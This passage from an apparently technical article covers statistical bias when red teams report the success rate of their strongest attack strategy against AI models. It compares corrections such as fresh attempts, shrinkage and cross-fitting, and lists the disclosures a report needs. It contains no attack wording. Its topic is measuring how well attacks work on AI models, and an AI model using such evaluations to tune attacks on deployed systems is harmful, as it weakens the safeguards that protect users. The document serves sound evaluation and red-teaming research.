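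| Remedy | Claim it supports | Data it needs | What it corrects | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni or Holm | This strategy beats the baseline | A p-value for every strategy tried | The chance of any false finding | The measured rate stays too high |
| Benjamini-Hochberg or e-BH | Most strategies on this list beat the baseline | A p-value or e-value for every strategy | The share of false findings | Gives no guarantee for one item picked from the list |
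| Fresh data | This strategy works at this rate | New attempts on the same system | Luck in the winner's rate | Reused goals bring the bias back |
| Cross-fitting or repeated splits | Our way of choosing finds attacks that work at this rate | The result of every attempt | Luck in the winner's rate | Each choice uses only part of the data |
| Shrinkage | This is our best estimate of the winner's true rate | Every strategy's rate and standard error | Luck, on average over many winners | Understates an exceptional attack |
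| Simultaneous interval | The true rate is in this range, whichever strategy won | The number of strategies that could have won | An interval that is too narrow | Wide, and wrong if the count is too low |
| Conditional or hybrid interval | The true rate is in this range, allowing for the win | The rates of the winner and its rivals | An interval that ignores the selection | The conditional form is very wide after a narrow win |
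| Set of plausible winners | The strongest strategy is one of these | Every strategy's result on every goal | False confidence in the ranking | May include nearly every strategy |

None of these remedies corrects for a judge that scores garbled text as a successful attack, or for attacks the team never tried.

The last remedy in the table comes from work on rankings of AI models. *The Leaderboard Lottery* used data modelled on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, and redrew the test prompts at random. The top-ranked model was actually the best only 0% to 58% of the time. The proposed remedy is to report every model that could plausibly be the best, in a set that contains the true best at least 95% of the time. In the running example, a strategy would have to trail the winner by roughly 15 points to be excluded, so nearly all twenty would usually stay in the set, which is correct because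 they are equally good.

### Spending 4,000 attempts

Suppose a red team can make 4,000 attempts in total and has twenty strategies to test, each with a true success rate of 20% and independent errors. If it makes 200 attempts with each strategy, each measured rate has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, and the highest measured rate is on average 5.3 points too high.

The team could instead make 100 attempts with each strategy and use the other 2,000 to test only the winner on new goals. The winner's success rate on those goals has no selection bias, and its standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 2,000), or about 0.9 points. Reducing the bias to 0.9 points with larger samples alone would take about 7,000 attempts per strategy, or 140,000 in all.

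The drawback is that chance has more influence on which strategy the team picks as the winner. This does no harm when the strategies are equally good, but otherwise the team may pick a weaker one. The last column of the table shows how often that would happen if one strategy had a true rate of 30% and the other nineteen had 20%. The two columns before it assume that all twenty have a true rate of 20%.

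| Attempts per strategy | Fresh attempts on the winner | Average bias | Standard error of the fresh rate | Chance of missing the 30% strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 5.3 points | – | 9% |
| 150 | 1,000 | none | 1.3 points | 17% |
| 100 | 2,000 | none | 0.9 points | 30% |

A team that misses the better strategy will then measure a weaker one precisely and report that its strongest attack works about 20% of the time. The loss is smaller when the true rates are spread out. If they vary around 20% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the winner's true rate averages 28.1% with 200 attempts per strategy and 27.3% with 100.

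The plan also needs 2,000 unused goals, which is more than most test sets contain. With only 500, the team could try each goal four times. If half of all goals are immune and the strategy succeeds on the others 40% of the time, the standard error would be 1.2 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for 2,000 goals tried once each.

Shrinkage lets the team use all 4,000 attempts for the search. When the strategies are equally good, it cuts the 5.3-point bias to about half a point. But it underestimates the single 30% strategy. If that strategy measured 30% and the others averaged 20%, the formula would lower its rate to about 24%. Shrinkage therefore suits a team that expects its strategies to be similar, while a team looking for a single unusual attack should run fresh attempts.

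### A hundred prompts that behave like three

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection*, a preprint posted in August 2026, compares several remedies on the same data. It studies the practice of trying many prompts on a small test set and reporting the best score. The data are four correctness matrices, which record whether each prompt answered each test item correctly. A researcher can use such a matrix to repeat the choice of the best prompt thousands of times without running the model again. The tasks were to classify the sentiment of film reviews, separate subjective from objective sentences, and sort news stories by topic.

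The bias grew with the number of prompts and shrank roughly with the square root of the number of items, as the simple formula predicts. With 100 prompts and 100 items, it reached 8.8 percentage points on the task with subjective sentences.

Sets of 105 to 111 prompts behaved like roughly 1.5 to 3.5 independent ones. Prompts written by a language model were the most alike. Their effective number was 2% to 4% of the actual number, compared with 14% to 24% for handwritten prompts and paraphrases. The preprint's prediction was the opposite. If the same is true of attacks, a red team that has a model write a hundred variations gets the equivalent of far fewer independent attacks.

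The preprint tested six ways to report the winner, judging them by bias, squared error and how often their 90% intervals contained the true value:

- The winner's score with no correction.
- A single split, with one part of the items for choosing and the other for measuring.
- A correction based on the full number of prompts.
- The same correction based on the effective number.
- Cross-fitting.
- A bootstrap estimate of the bias, from redrawing the items at random.

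Correcting for the effective number of prompts was better than correcting for the full number on all three criteria, and it matched or beat every other method on squared error. Correcting for the full number was worse than making no correction, because it subtracted far too much. A common bound of this kind, √(2 ln *m*) standard errors, can be as much as 15 points for 105 prompts on 100 items, well above the 8.8-point bias. This result suggests that similarity between prompts reduces the bias, whereas the preprint describes it as making the bias worse.

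The study used models with only 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and measured the accuracy of prompts, not the success of attacks. Its replay method was tested on a real search, in which an evolutionary algorithm improved prompts step by step, and the bias of that search fell within the range the replays predicted on all three tasks. The best use of a fixed budget depended on the task. Where accuracy was already close to its ceiling, nearly all of the budget was best used for more test items, but where prompts could still improve a lot, trying more of them continued to help.

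An effective number derived with one formula is hard to use in another. Under the simple formula, 3.5 independent prompts on 100 items could produce a bias of at most 4.7 points, not 8.8. The effective number also depends on how it is calculated. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026) studied automated searches for trading strategies and found that about 100 trials were equivalent to 10 to 32 independent ones by one measure and 6 to 8 by another. With a standard error of 4 points, the simple formula gives a bias of 10.0 points for 100 independent strategies, 8.3 for 32 and 5.1 for 6. A team that has the result of every attempt can estimate the bias with a bootstrap instead of choosing among these numbers.

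Counting only the strategies in the final report corrects too little for selection. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026) gives a trading example with 14,580 combinations of settings and random seeds, of which eight appear in the results table. It warns that correcting for eight would understate the selection "by three orders of magnitude". The count would be too low by that much, but the bias grows slowly with the count. For independent, equally good candidates, the bias is 1.4 standard errors with eight candidates and 3.9 with 14,580.

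### Choosing the winner and valuing it

A red team uses the same results to choose its strongest attack and to estimate how strong it is. Berman and colleagues show that a good method for one task can be poor for the other. In their simulations, the best way to choose was to take the option with the highest uncorrected average across all the data. Corrections help the estimate only when the options are close.

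Their main simulations had two treatments and 20 to 100 participants. When the treatments were equally good, cross-fitting gave the least biased estimate. When they differed by at least 0.8 standard deviations of the individual outcomes, the uncorrected estimate was best, because a correction mostly added noise. For smaller differences, cross-fitting and the bootstrap both reduced the bias. The advice on squared error is inconsistent for equal treatments, with shrinkage recommended in the summary table and the bootstrap in the conclusion.

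A difference of 0.8 standard deviations is large for attacks, equivalent to the gap between success rates of 20% and 56%. But whether a correction is needed depends on how large the gap is relative to its standard error. In the simulations with 100 participants, 0.8 standard deviations was four standard errors of the difference. With 1,000 goals per strategy and success rates near 20%, a gap of only about 7 percentage points would also be about four standard errors.

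Splitting the data can do more harm than good. Suppose two strategies have true success rates of 20% and 30%, and the team tries each on 100 goals. If the team uses all the data to choose, it picks the weaker strategy 5% of the time and overstates the chosen strategy's rate by 0.6 points on average. If it chooses on half of the goals and measures on the other half, the bias disappears, but it picks the weaker strategy 12% of the time. The chosen strategy's true rate is then 0.7 points lower on average, and the standard error of the estimate rises from about 4.6 to 6.5 points.

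Berman and colleagues also ran simulations based on real online experiments, in which companies show visitors different versions of a web page. They assumed that 82% of the versions had no effect, just as most attacks on a well-defended system might be no better than the baseline. When two to ten versions shared 5,700 visitors, choosing the one with the highest uncorrected result still lost the least. Cross-fitting gave the least biased estimates when there were few versions, but shrinkage and the bootstrap did relatively better as the number grew.

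Hu and Tang found a similar difference between remedies in systems that rewrite their own prompts. Scoring the first and last prompts on 64 fresh items removed the average bias from the reported gain, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. Stricter rules for accepting a change did not produce better final prompts than keeping whichever prompt scored highest. These included a rule that confirmed each winner on a second half of the items.

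Some corrections can make an estimate worse. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse* checked several methods against repeat measurements in six sets of genetic data. Conditional methods, which correct each result separately for having passed a significance threshold, often had larger errors than no correction. Shrinkage and the bootstrap usually helped, but every method increased the error in one set of diabetes data, where 31 significant results reflected very few independent signals. The review suggests having at least 30 independent signals before relying on shrinkage or the bootstrap. That number may not apply to red teaming, but twenty partly overlapping strategies provide little independent data for either method.

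### What a report has to disclose

Readers can apply these remedies themselves only if the red team publishes what the calculations need. *QuantCortex* (2026), which audits tests of trading strategies, describes the same problem in finance. One standard correction there uses the effective number of strategies tried and the spread of their results. Another needs the full set of candidates, with data that the analyst can resample together. For red teaming, the remedies in the table require at least five disclosures:

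- The number of strategies tried, including discarded versions. Bonferroni, Holm and simultaneous intervals all depend on it.
- The number of goals and of attempts per goal. Without them, a reader cannot calculate a standard error or tell a single-attempt rate from an ASR@100.
- The rule for stopping. If a strategy has a true rate of 20% and the team stops at its first success, successes divided by attempts will average 40%.
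- The overlap of goals, meaning which goals the team used to refine, compare and confirm each strategy. Readers need this to judge how correlated the strategies' errors are and whether the confirmation data were really fresh.
- The full results for the losing strategies. Shrinkage needs their average and spread, and a conditional interval needs the runner-up's rate.

Suppose a report gives a 28% success rate for its strongest attack and no other results. If readers also learn that the team tried twenty strategies on 100 goals each, they can calculate that luck could have added about 7.5 points. The other strategies' success rates allow a more precise correction. If all twenty rates average 20% with a standard deviation of 4 points, shrinkage lowers the estimate for the strongest attack to about 20%. If the standard deviation is instead 6.4 points, shrinkage lowers the estimate to 25%. If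 every other strategy scored below 10%, luck had almost no influence on which one won, and the 28% needs little or no correction.

Published reports seldom give this much detail. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading AI models, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials. None of the documents described how strongly the trials depended on one another. Kaur proposes a 22-field template for reporting tests that found no failures, with fields that include the unit of counting and the number of responses per prompt. The template has no field for the number of strategies or versions tried, so a team could fill it in completely without revealing how many it had chosen from.

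A red team without a full record of its trials can report its results as applying only to the strategies in the study, as *QuantCortex* does when the history of trials is incomplete. It can also test the winning strategy on fresh data, which works even if nobody knows how many strategies were tried before. If it runs a fresh test, it has to disclose the number of fresh goals and attempts, the stopping rule, and whether it ran any other fresh tests.

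Publishing the losing results need not help attackers. In the running example, the report could include a file of 2,000 rows, each with a strategy code, a goal code and the judge's verdict. Readers would also need a short description of each strategy to group similar ones, but they would not need the wording of any attack.
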